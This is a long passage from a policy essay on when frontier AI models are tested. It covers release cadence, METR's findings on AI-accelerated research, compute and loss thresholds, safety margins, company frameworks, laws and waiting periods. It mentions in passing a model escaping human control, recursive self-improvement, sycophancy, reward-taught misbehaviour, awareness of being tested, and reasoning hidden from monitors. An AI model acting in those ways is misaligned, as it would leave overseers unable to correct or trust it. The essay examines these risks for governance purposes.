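For the fourth premise, a rough estimate of the problem is the number of new versions a company ships before a study's findings arrive. That number is about the length of the study divided by the time between releases. If Google's fourth model came seven weeks after its first, the three intervals between releases averaged about 2.3 weeks. At that pace, the company would release about five more versions during a 12-week study of one model.

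Twelve weeks is a realistic length for a serious study. On 12 August 2026, METR's staff began work at Anthropic on a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and they published their report on 5 November. The table compares several kinds of lesson at Google's release pace and at Moonshot's, which took 14 weeks to go from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

| Lesson | Time to learn it | New versions at one every 2.3 weeks | New versions at one every 14 weeks |
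|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious fault, like GPT-4o's flattery | 3 days | 0.2 | Fewer than 0.1 |
| Results of a standard outside evaluation | 2 weeks | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Results of a study as long as METR's | 12 weeks | 5 | 0.9 |
| Effects on jobs or schooling | 2 years | 45 | 7 |

Counting versions can exaggerate the problem, because some versions change much less than others. A finding about Carbon probably also applies to Neon in most respects. If a finding has a 90% chance of remaining true with each new version, it has a 59% chance of still being true after five. That chance may be much higher if all five versions share the same pretraining and the finding is about what the model knows, or lower if the finding is about behaviour that each round of post-training reshapes.

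Releasing more often also doesn't change how far the technology moves during a study. If a company's models gain one point a week on some scale of dangerous skill, then after 12 weeks its latest model will be 12 points ahead of the one in the study, whether the company has released one model that is 12 points better or six that are each two points better than the last. More frequent releases give the company more chances to stop partway, which helps if the danger becomes apparent within a couple of weeks, but they leave less time to test each version. With 2.3 weeks between releases, there is just enough time for a standard evaluation of one or two weeks, but not for a trial lasting several weeks.

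The speed of progress therefore matters more than the number of releases, and progress seems to have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the old pace, models change as much during a 12-week study as they used to in 24 weeks. At 1.3 or 3 times, they would change as much as they used to in about 16 or 36 weeks.

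The public evidence for this is that the combined score of Anthropic's models across many benchmarks has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

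METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

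One finding from the same investigation came late. In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The review appeared 16 weeks after 15 July, so people may have lost nearly four months of the preparation time that the threshold is supposed to give them.

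AI could speed up evaluation studies as well as model development. Automated tests already take only days, and AI agents can read more transcripts than any team of people, although METR found them unreliable at this in July. But an uplift trial still has to wait for human participants, and a study of two years of schooling still takes two years. As AI research gets faster, the results of slow studies will fall further behind the latest models, and these results include many of the findings about people.

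A company can also slow down to give itself time to learn from earlier models, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is half the length of METR's study, but the delay could still be useful if the company already knows what it needs to fix.

### Depending on the whole series

Collingridge distinguished corrigibility from controllability. A technology is corrigible if people can easily correct specific errors, and controllable if society can change the direction of its development quickly and at a reasonable cost. Iterative release can make each model highly corrigible without making the direction of AI development any easier to change.

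Replacing a model has become routine. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon replaced Argon, another recent model, in Google's Gemini app. Users kept the same app, so they could continue whatever habits they had built around it, and Google could still have the same reasons for wanting those habits to continue.

OpenAI noticed this kind of dependence after the sycophancy episode. People had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. The habit grew while OpenAI was updating GPT-4o every couple of months, so it did not depend on any one version, and restoring an earlier version would not remove it. Some people do become attached to a particular model, as the protests that brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 showed, but attachment to having such a model at all is more widespread.

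A series of small steps can also hide a large change in risk. Suppose a company allows each model to be up to 5% riskier than the one before. After 20 releases, the risk could be 2.65 times the original level. At one release every 2.3 weeks, this would take less than 11 months, without anyone approving a step that looked big. Comparing each model with a fixed reference point, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the drift. In Lindblom's version of incrementalism, the people affected could also object along the way.

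Frequent replacement reduces one kind of entrenchment. A company that changes models every few weeks gets good at it, and its business customers learn to build software that still works after a change, so withdrawing a single dangerous model should cause less disruption. Meanwhile, people reorganise their work around AI, which makes it harder to withdraw AI from that work altogether.

### AI as a normal technology

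Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have plenty of time to learn. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Researchers first have to invent a method, such as large language models. Companies then have to turn it into useful products, and people and organisations have to start using them and adapt their work. Each stage can only go so fast, so rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't produce equally rapid change outside it.

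If they are right, the number of versions released is a poor measure of how late a study's findings come. At Google's pace, a two-year study of employment would end about 45 versions after it began. But if the full effect on employment takes 30 years to arrive, the study would take up less than 7% of that time, and governments could still act on most of the problem. For harms that grow with adoption, people have to learn faster than the economy changes, which is much easier than learning faster than the models change.

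Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of AI, and reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI's abilities suddenly come to far exceed human ones. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to misuse and accidents. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They present all this as the outcome they consider most typical, and say they have tried to make predictions that could prove them wrong.

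Some kinds of adoption have been faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. ChatGPT reached 500 million weekly users less than two and a half years after its launch. Anyone with a phone could start using it the same day, whereas a factory had to be rebuilt around electric motors before it gained much from them. The argument that adoption has speed limits is most convincing for hospitals, schools and large firms, which have to change rules and retrain staff, and much less convincing for personal use, where a sycophantic chatbot would do harm.

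People who expect abrupt change think the wider economy's slow adoption of AI gives little protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. He reads METR's findings as a sign that this could be less than a year away, and thinks such rapid change would probably kill everyone. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, progress could meet obstacles, or people could choose to stop.

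METR's findings give this view some support, but less than Mowshowitz thinks. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. A doubling in the rate of progress on benchmarks is far short of a runaway process, although such a process might begin this way.

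Narayanan and Kapoor could accept METR's estimate and still expect slow change in the economy, because METR measured models' capabilities, not how society uses them. Their position is weakest on AI research, because an AI company can adopt its own models in days without persuading outside customers or waiting for a regulator. If AI does become able to improve itself, it could do so inside a single company while the rest of the economy is still learning to use the previous year's products.

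The two sides also differ over OpenAI's argument that release helps safety. If progress is continuous, a problem in today's model is a useful warning about tomorrow's, but if progress is abrupt, today's models may behave well because they are too weak to do otherwise, and their record will reassure people just when they should be worried. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the company's assumptions, and he thinks its document is strong if one grants them.

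### Where learning from releases works

Iterative release escapes the dilemma when users notice a fault quickly, the company hosts the model, and the harm in the meantime is tolerable. An annoying personality and many software bugs meet these conditions, and testing until nothing could go wrong would take far longer than finding and fixing them in use. Ordinary scams and other small-scale misuse partly meet them, since the company can learn from each case and block the next, but by then the victims have lost their money, and unlike the users, they never chose to try the product.

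Releasing models more often does little to ease or worsen the dilemma for slow effects on employment, education or people's judgement. Researchers can follow the use of AI over several years, even if no single version lasts that long. They would learn more if companies kept some versions available for comparison, or introduced a change in some places before others. The main difficulty is changing course once the results come in, which gets harder every year as society grows more dependent on the whole series of models.

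Frequent releases make the dilemma worse for rare or hidden faults, which take so long to find that the model has usually changed by then. Repeated repairs can also give a false sense of progress. Suppose a model has ten faults that users can see and ten that they can't, and each new version removes half of the visible ones. After three versions, just over one visible fault is left on average, so complaints have fallen by almost 90%. But all ten hidden faults remain, so the total has fallen by less than half. If the model has meanwhile become more capable, the hidden faults may do more harm than all twenty did at the start.

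Iteration is least suitable for irreversible harm. A developer can't learn by trial and error whether a model will permanently escape human control or help someone start a pandemic, because there may be no chance to try again after the first error. Staged access can reduce these risks if the early stages are secure, but the developer needs strong evidence of safety before moving to the next stage. Collingridge's rule of avoiding decisions that can't be taken in small steps would count against releasing such a model at all.

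A company that releases a mixed product faces all of these risks at once. GPT-4o's personality could safely change every two months, with users reporting the mistakes, but the same update could bring a jump in hacking skill like K3.1 Pro's, which is not safe to handle that way. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that the risks of future models might become unacceptable even relative to their benefits. It suggested limiting such models to trusted users, or releasing only the tools and technologies they had helped develop. That would let the company keep learning from release where mistakes do little harm, provided it can tell before each release which kind of mistake it might be making.

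## Rules that fix when tests take place

A developer that decides when to test each model as it goes along does so under pressure to launch, which can also lead it to dismiss a late alarm. A rule written in advance reduces some of that pressure. Most such rules require a test when the computing power used in training has grown by a set amount, when a set time has passed, when the company is about to take a step such as releasing the model, or when a cheaper test has produced a warning.

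| Trigger | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training computation | Bigger models, even partway through pretraining | Gains from better methods, data and tools |
| Elapsed time | Gains that build up slowly, and models that nobody plans to release | A jump between two test dates |
| An event (internal use, release, major update) | Changes in who can use a model and for what | Growth between events, and updates that the company considers minor |
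| A warning from a cheaper test | Sudden jumps at any time | Abilities that the cheaper test does not measure |

### Events, calendars and warnings

Event triggers suit harms that depend on access. Somebody has to approve a release or give staff a new model, so the test comes before a decision the company can still postpone. But the event is hard to define. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to make only subtle changes, and Moonshot numbered K3.1 Pro like a minor revision. If a rule covers only "major" updates, the developer has to judge whether an update is major before testing it, although the test is partly meant to answer that question.

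A fixed schedule requires no such judgement. It also covers gains that arrive without new training, such as better scaffolds. But models do not improve at a steady rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Three months at the new rate bring as much progress as 21 months at the old one, so models may now change much more between quarterly tests than they used to. These figures measure how well the models predict OpenAI's own code, which is only loosely related to danger. METR also found that a broader index of capabilities had not sped up nearly as much, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' loss figures.

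Warning triggers rely on tests that take few enough resources to run all the time. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment that a developer can use in sequence. The developer first compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it already considers safe. If the new model is not clearly weaker, specialists test whether it can supply the particular skills that most people lack and would need to cause harm. If it can, novices attempt large parts of a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without it. Companies often run these assessments in parallel or in a different order.

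The sequence can be no more sensitive than its first step. If the cheap test flags 80% of dangerous models and the expensive one catches 95% of those it examines, the two together catch 76%. The cheap test is also likely to miss new kinds of ability. The Forum gives the example of a model whose new type of input or output makes it more useful in a biology laboratory. Such a model may need thorough testing even if it scores below frontier models on general benchmarks.

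### Computation as a trigger

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence against relying on training computation to trigger tests. This trigger seems convenient because a developer knows roughly how much computation a run will use before it starts. But according to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding that figure. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it.

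Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for a frontier model, so a model can be among the best in the world and fall below it. A rule based on growth has a similar problem. Suppose a developer must test whenever its training computation grows fourfold. If it keeps computation constant but makes its methods four times as efficient, its latest model is as good as one trained the old way with four times the computation, yet the rule doesn't require a test. Some companies have therefore used "effective computation", which also counts efficiency gains. The developer then has to estimate its own efficiency, which is harder for an outsider to check than a count of operations.

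In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figures really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶. If they did, the threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models for now but will cover fewer of them as methods improve.

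Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10²⁵. This tenfold cut would help for a limited time. If methods became four times as efficient every year, for example, it would offset about 20 months of progress. The investor David Sacks objects that a bill Anthropic drafted with this threshold would eventually cover much smaller startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He has a point, because a threshold low enough to cover the most efficient developer will also cover less efficient developers whose models are far from the frontier. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as California does for its heaviest duties.

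Another option is to measure pretraining loss instead of computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. OpenAI's own models show how much this matters. The index in this table is Anthropic's combined measure of performance on many benchmarks:

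| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was much more capable. Developers could also make their models' loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers do not pay for low loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so would be bad at predicting ordinary text. They still think a loss limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development.

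Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. When Anthropic put four models of increasing size through similar post-training, their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so nobody can monitor it.

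These objections apply more strongly to a limit than to a trigger. If loss crosses the threshold for a harmless reason, a limit stops the project, while a trigger only requires the developer to run a test. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which is useful for a trigger. But a developer that used loss would need another trigger for the reinforcement learning phase, in which o1 and o3 made most of their gains.

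### How large a safety margin should be

Whichever trigger it uses, a company needs to act before a model reaches the dangerous level, because the model may improve between tests and while the company responds. The safety margin is the gap between the level that triggers action and the dangerous level.

Suppose a measure of some dangerous ability doubles every d months. The company tests every Δ months and needs m months to respond, perhaps to build filters or improve its security. In the worst case, a model is just below the action level at one test, so the company does nothing until the next. By the time the response is ready, Δ + m months have passed and the ability has doubled (Δ + m)/d times. To be ready in time, the company has to set the action level at:

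danger level ÷ 2^((Δ + m)/d)

If a company tests every three months and takes three months to respond, an ability that doubles every four months can grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, before the response is complete. If the danger level is 100, the company must therefore act at about 35. If the ability doubles every two months, it can grow by a factor of 8, so the company must act at 12.5.

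| Doubling time | Months between tests | Months to respond | Divide by | Act at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 35 |
| 2 months | 3 | 3 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 months | 1 | 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 2 months | 0 (constant testing) | 3 | 2.8 | 35 |
| 2 months | 3 | 1 | 4 | 25 |

Testing more often helps only up to a point. If the ability doubles every two months, even a company that tests constantly needs a factor of 2.8, because its response still takes three months. Preparing the response in advance helps as much as testing sooner. The formula assumes that the ability keeps growing during the response. A company that can pause training on the day of the result has to allow only for the time between tests.

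The margin can fail badly if progress speeds up after the company sets it. Suppose a company expects a doubling time of four months and plans to act at 35. If the true doubling time is two months, a model just below 35 at one test reaches 100 by the next. When the response is ready three months later, the model is at about 280. This mistake is realistic, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024.

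When an index rises by points instead of doubling, the company subtracts a margin from the threshold instead of dividing it. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 175.8 on Anthropic's index in August 2026 and 186.3 in November, a rise of about 3.5 points a month. If that pace continued, a company that needed three months between tests and three to respond would have to act 21 points below the threshold, roughly the gap between o3, released in 2025, and Fable 5, released in June 2026. Three months is too short to establish a trend, and Anthropic tested o3 and Fable 5 under different conditions, but a margin of a few points would clearly be too small.

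A large margin can also lead a company to restrict a harmless model. A company that acts at 12.5 when the danger is at 100 is relying on a forecast about the model's successors, so it faces the information problem again. Testers may have failed to draw out everything a model can do, and if the true level could be twice what they measured, the company has to halve the action level once more.

### What companies have promised

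The first company policies used both growth in computation and elapsed time to decide when to test. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities at every fourfold increase in effective computation and every three months. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for a test at every twofold increase. Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If effective computation had doubled every six months, these multiples alone would have required a test every six months at OpenAI, every 12 at Anthropic and about every 15 at Google DeepMind. No company explained in detail why it chose its multiple.

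Later versions relied less on such multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 revision tied testing mainly to deployment. The policy covered frontier models intended for release, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced the frontier. In its 2025 revision, Google DeepMind promised to test its most powerful models regularly, with alert levels set below the dangerous levels, but gave no fixed interval between tests.

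Under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which dates from 2026, the company will publish a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The reports cover internal models only when Anthropic determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Anthropic needs evidence to determine this, so the rule works only if the company has already tested its internal models. An update in April 2026 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of Anthropic's board, to request an outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers, as Anthropic records in its list of changes.

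Most of these policies leave a lot to the company's discretion. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best policy, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. The median was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to testing. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 39% on that part and 54% overall. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice, and some of the policies have changed since the study.

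### If-then commitments and pausing together

A company making an if-then commitment might promise before testing that if a model helps novices finish more than half of a simulated weapons project, the company will not release it until its filters stop 99% of expert attacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends commitments under which a company that cannot reach the required level of protection pauses development or deployment until it can.

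If executives set the threshold before training begins, they can put it where they think it belongs, without being swayed by sunk costs. To ignore it a year later, after spending several hundred million dollars, they would have to break a public promise. Staff also know early which protections the company will need, so they have time to build them.

But many companies' promises are too vague to break. According to the same study, most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing, and leave unclear who has the final say. Under several policies, companies judge risk relative to competitors, so if one lowers its standards, others can follow without violating their own policies. Most policies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, and a company cannot write an if-then rule for a risk it has not thought of.

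A promise to pause is also hard for a company to keep alone, because pausing puts it at a disadvantage to its competitors. It therefore has good reason to want them to accept the same conditions. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy removed some earlier requirements that many people had read as a commitment to stop unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

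*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that developer pauses some of its research and notifies other developers, who pause similar work. They all study the danger and resume research once they have adequate protections. They could organise this through public promises, a contract, a shared auditor or a law. Under any of these, the company that reports a problem would not fall behind its competitors, which removes much of the disincentive to act on a late result.

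The scheme depends on companies reporting honestly and being able to check that everyone has stopped. An agreement among competitors to halt work may also violate competition law, as Alaga and Schuett discuss. A government could avoid this legal problem by ordering the pause itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests temporarily requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. Later they might have to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Researchers could still invent more efficient methods during such a pause, and companies might stockpile training data beforehand.

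### What the law requires

The main laws require companies to have a plan for testing but let them decide most of the timing. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Developers who sign agree to do a full assessment before a model goes on the European market and lighter tests along the way, at points they choose based on measures such as time, training computation, stage of development or user access. They also have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months and include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

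The EU rules apply to models that a company places on the European market. They also cover the development of those models, and therefore some internal use. They may not cover a model that a company never intends to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. The law does not set how long before release they must finish testing, or require them to test before internal use begins.

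The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about 0.3% of the cost of a $300 million training run. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it is still unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework, and a vague framework makes this harder to settle. The law's effect will therefore depend largely on enforcement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

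A federal executive order of June 2026 provides a 30-day window for voluntary testing. Thirty days is enough for what AISI calls a standard evaluation, and perhaps for a short uplift trial. But a company in a hurry can decline, and the order does not require anyone to test a model before using it internally.

The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a stricter rule proposed in the Massachusetts Senate, which would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Unlike a rule tied to release, it would apply even in a year when a company released nothing.

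### Amodei's principles for legislation

In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a federal law that would move the deadlines much earlier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also have to test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

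Tests triggered by either of these events would come before the harms that a release deadline misses, but an assessment at the start of training would have to rely on forecasts.

Lifland supports the assessments and the power to block, although he expects bitter disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. But he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach a certain capability without matching improvements in safety. A cap does not require agreement on how dangerous a model is, though it slows harmless and dangerous research equally.

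Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go further than a federal law, and that companies that comply with the federal law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He disagrees that careful work by developers can make the risks very small, and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, better-timed assessments would mostly produce evidence that companies should not be building the next model.

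The principles go further than the bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress that autumn. After the draft leaked, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said it left out some ideas, such as those on pacing, because staff were still working out whether and how to put them into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft bill doesn't include everything its drafters want, but thinks it was a very bad sign that Anthropic offered such a weak bill as a starting point.

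### Waiting before a model builds its successor

Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days and applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Of these proposals, a waiting period addresses the timing problem most directly, because it gives testers time with a finished model before the company builds anything on it.

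Under the commitment, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. During the 14 days, staff may still use the model for work other than research on future capabilities, so the wait does little to protect against theft or an agent that escapes during testing. The commitment also sets no condition that must be met when the 14 days end, so other parts of Anthropic's policy have to determine what happens if a test result is worrying.

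Lifland estimates how much such waits would slow progress if companies kept to them as AI took over more of the research. His figures are medians of very wide ranges:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

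He considers the shorter wait worthwhile, partly as practice, but recommends one longer than 90 days. Häggström is much harsher. He supposes that an AI nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away, and that all progress halts during each wait. Even then, six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. He also objects to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer period unless competitors do the same, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should accept any available delay unconditionally.

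Häggström judges the wait as a way to postpone catastrophe, and it is very short for that purpose. Whether it is long enough for testing depends on what testers can finish in that time. The longer period would allow an uplift trial and leave time to respond to the results. A study as long as METR's 12-week investigation at Anthropic would barely fit into 90 days and would not fit into 60.

AI Futures Project suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training. Companies would then probably release most models to the public before using them to build new ones, which would give society time to notice problems. The rule would slow progress most if AI improves itself quickly, so people who doubt that it will should expect the rule to slow progress little. However, auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and companies could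 exploit any exceptions for safety work or monitoring.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to that of its staff. They are already there when something changes, so they do not depend on anyone choosing the right date for a test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they will verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as the share of research done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. A sudden change in one of these figures could trigger a fuller test.

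Anthropic gave six METR employees such access in October 2026. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations the following month, each with an agreed scope, and can also ask for delays in publication. These arrangements are a big improvement on a few days with a model through a shared connection. Evaluators of this kind might also have relayed OpenAI's early warning of May 2026 about its agents' messages if their scope had included both teams involved.

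The evaluators can report a danger, but they cannot stop a training run. Companies also grant them access voluntarily and could withdraw it after a critical report. Amodei wants the law to require this access and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. A legal right of access would remove the threat of exclusion but not the everyday pressure of working among people who want to launch a product. AI Futures Project warns that companies will try to persuade outside assessors that their AI is not risky, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this.

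### Reports on a schedule

METR favours periodic risk reports, which assess everything a company is running at a given time, over reports that accompany each launch. Launch reports describe one product and are often written in a rush. Periodic reports can cover internal models, how several models work together, and security across the company, and they are due even if a launch is delayed or cancelled.

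Periodic reports can be out of date before the next one appears. At the pace of August to November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model would gain between 10 and 21 points on the company's index in the three to six months between Risk Reports. Outside review adds to the delay. METR's review of one part of the August report appeared 16 weeks after the date the report described. Periodic reporting therefore also needs a rule that requires a company to issue an update when it begins using a much stronger model.

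Readers also have to take much of a report on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster progress. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from the reviewers and showed them a draft of its internal review. Readers without that access could not have checked the report's conclusions.

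### Rules that produce evidence first

All these rules raise the evidence dilemma for governments. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a government that waits for strong evidence before making any rules may never get it, because companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to look for more. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They conclude that the first rules should be designed to produce evidence.

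"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for rules that produce evidence about AI risks, including that developers document and assess their models, report incidents, give outside researchers access and protect whistleblowers. A government needs much less proof to justify these rules than to justify banning a model, because it can require a developer to investigate whether a model is dangerous without already knowing that it is. If the model turns out to be safe, the company has lost some staff time and perhaps a few weeks. The rules are also easy to relax, which fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse.

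Critics can reply that reporting rules burden companies, especially small ones. Sacks makes this complaint about the low threshold in Anthropic's bill. Companies may also hesitate to look for dangers they would have to disclose, unless the law requires the tests as well as the disclosure.

A more serious problem is that the evidence may not change any decision. SB 53 gives California regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but it does not specify what finding would require a company to stop. A legislature could add if-then conditions later, after a year or two of reports has shown what a normal one looks like. Waiting makes sense for harms that develop slowly, but for a model that could escape or help start a pandemic, the first alarming report might arrive before the legislature had decided how to respond.
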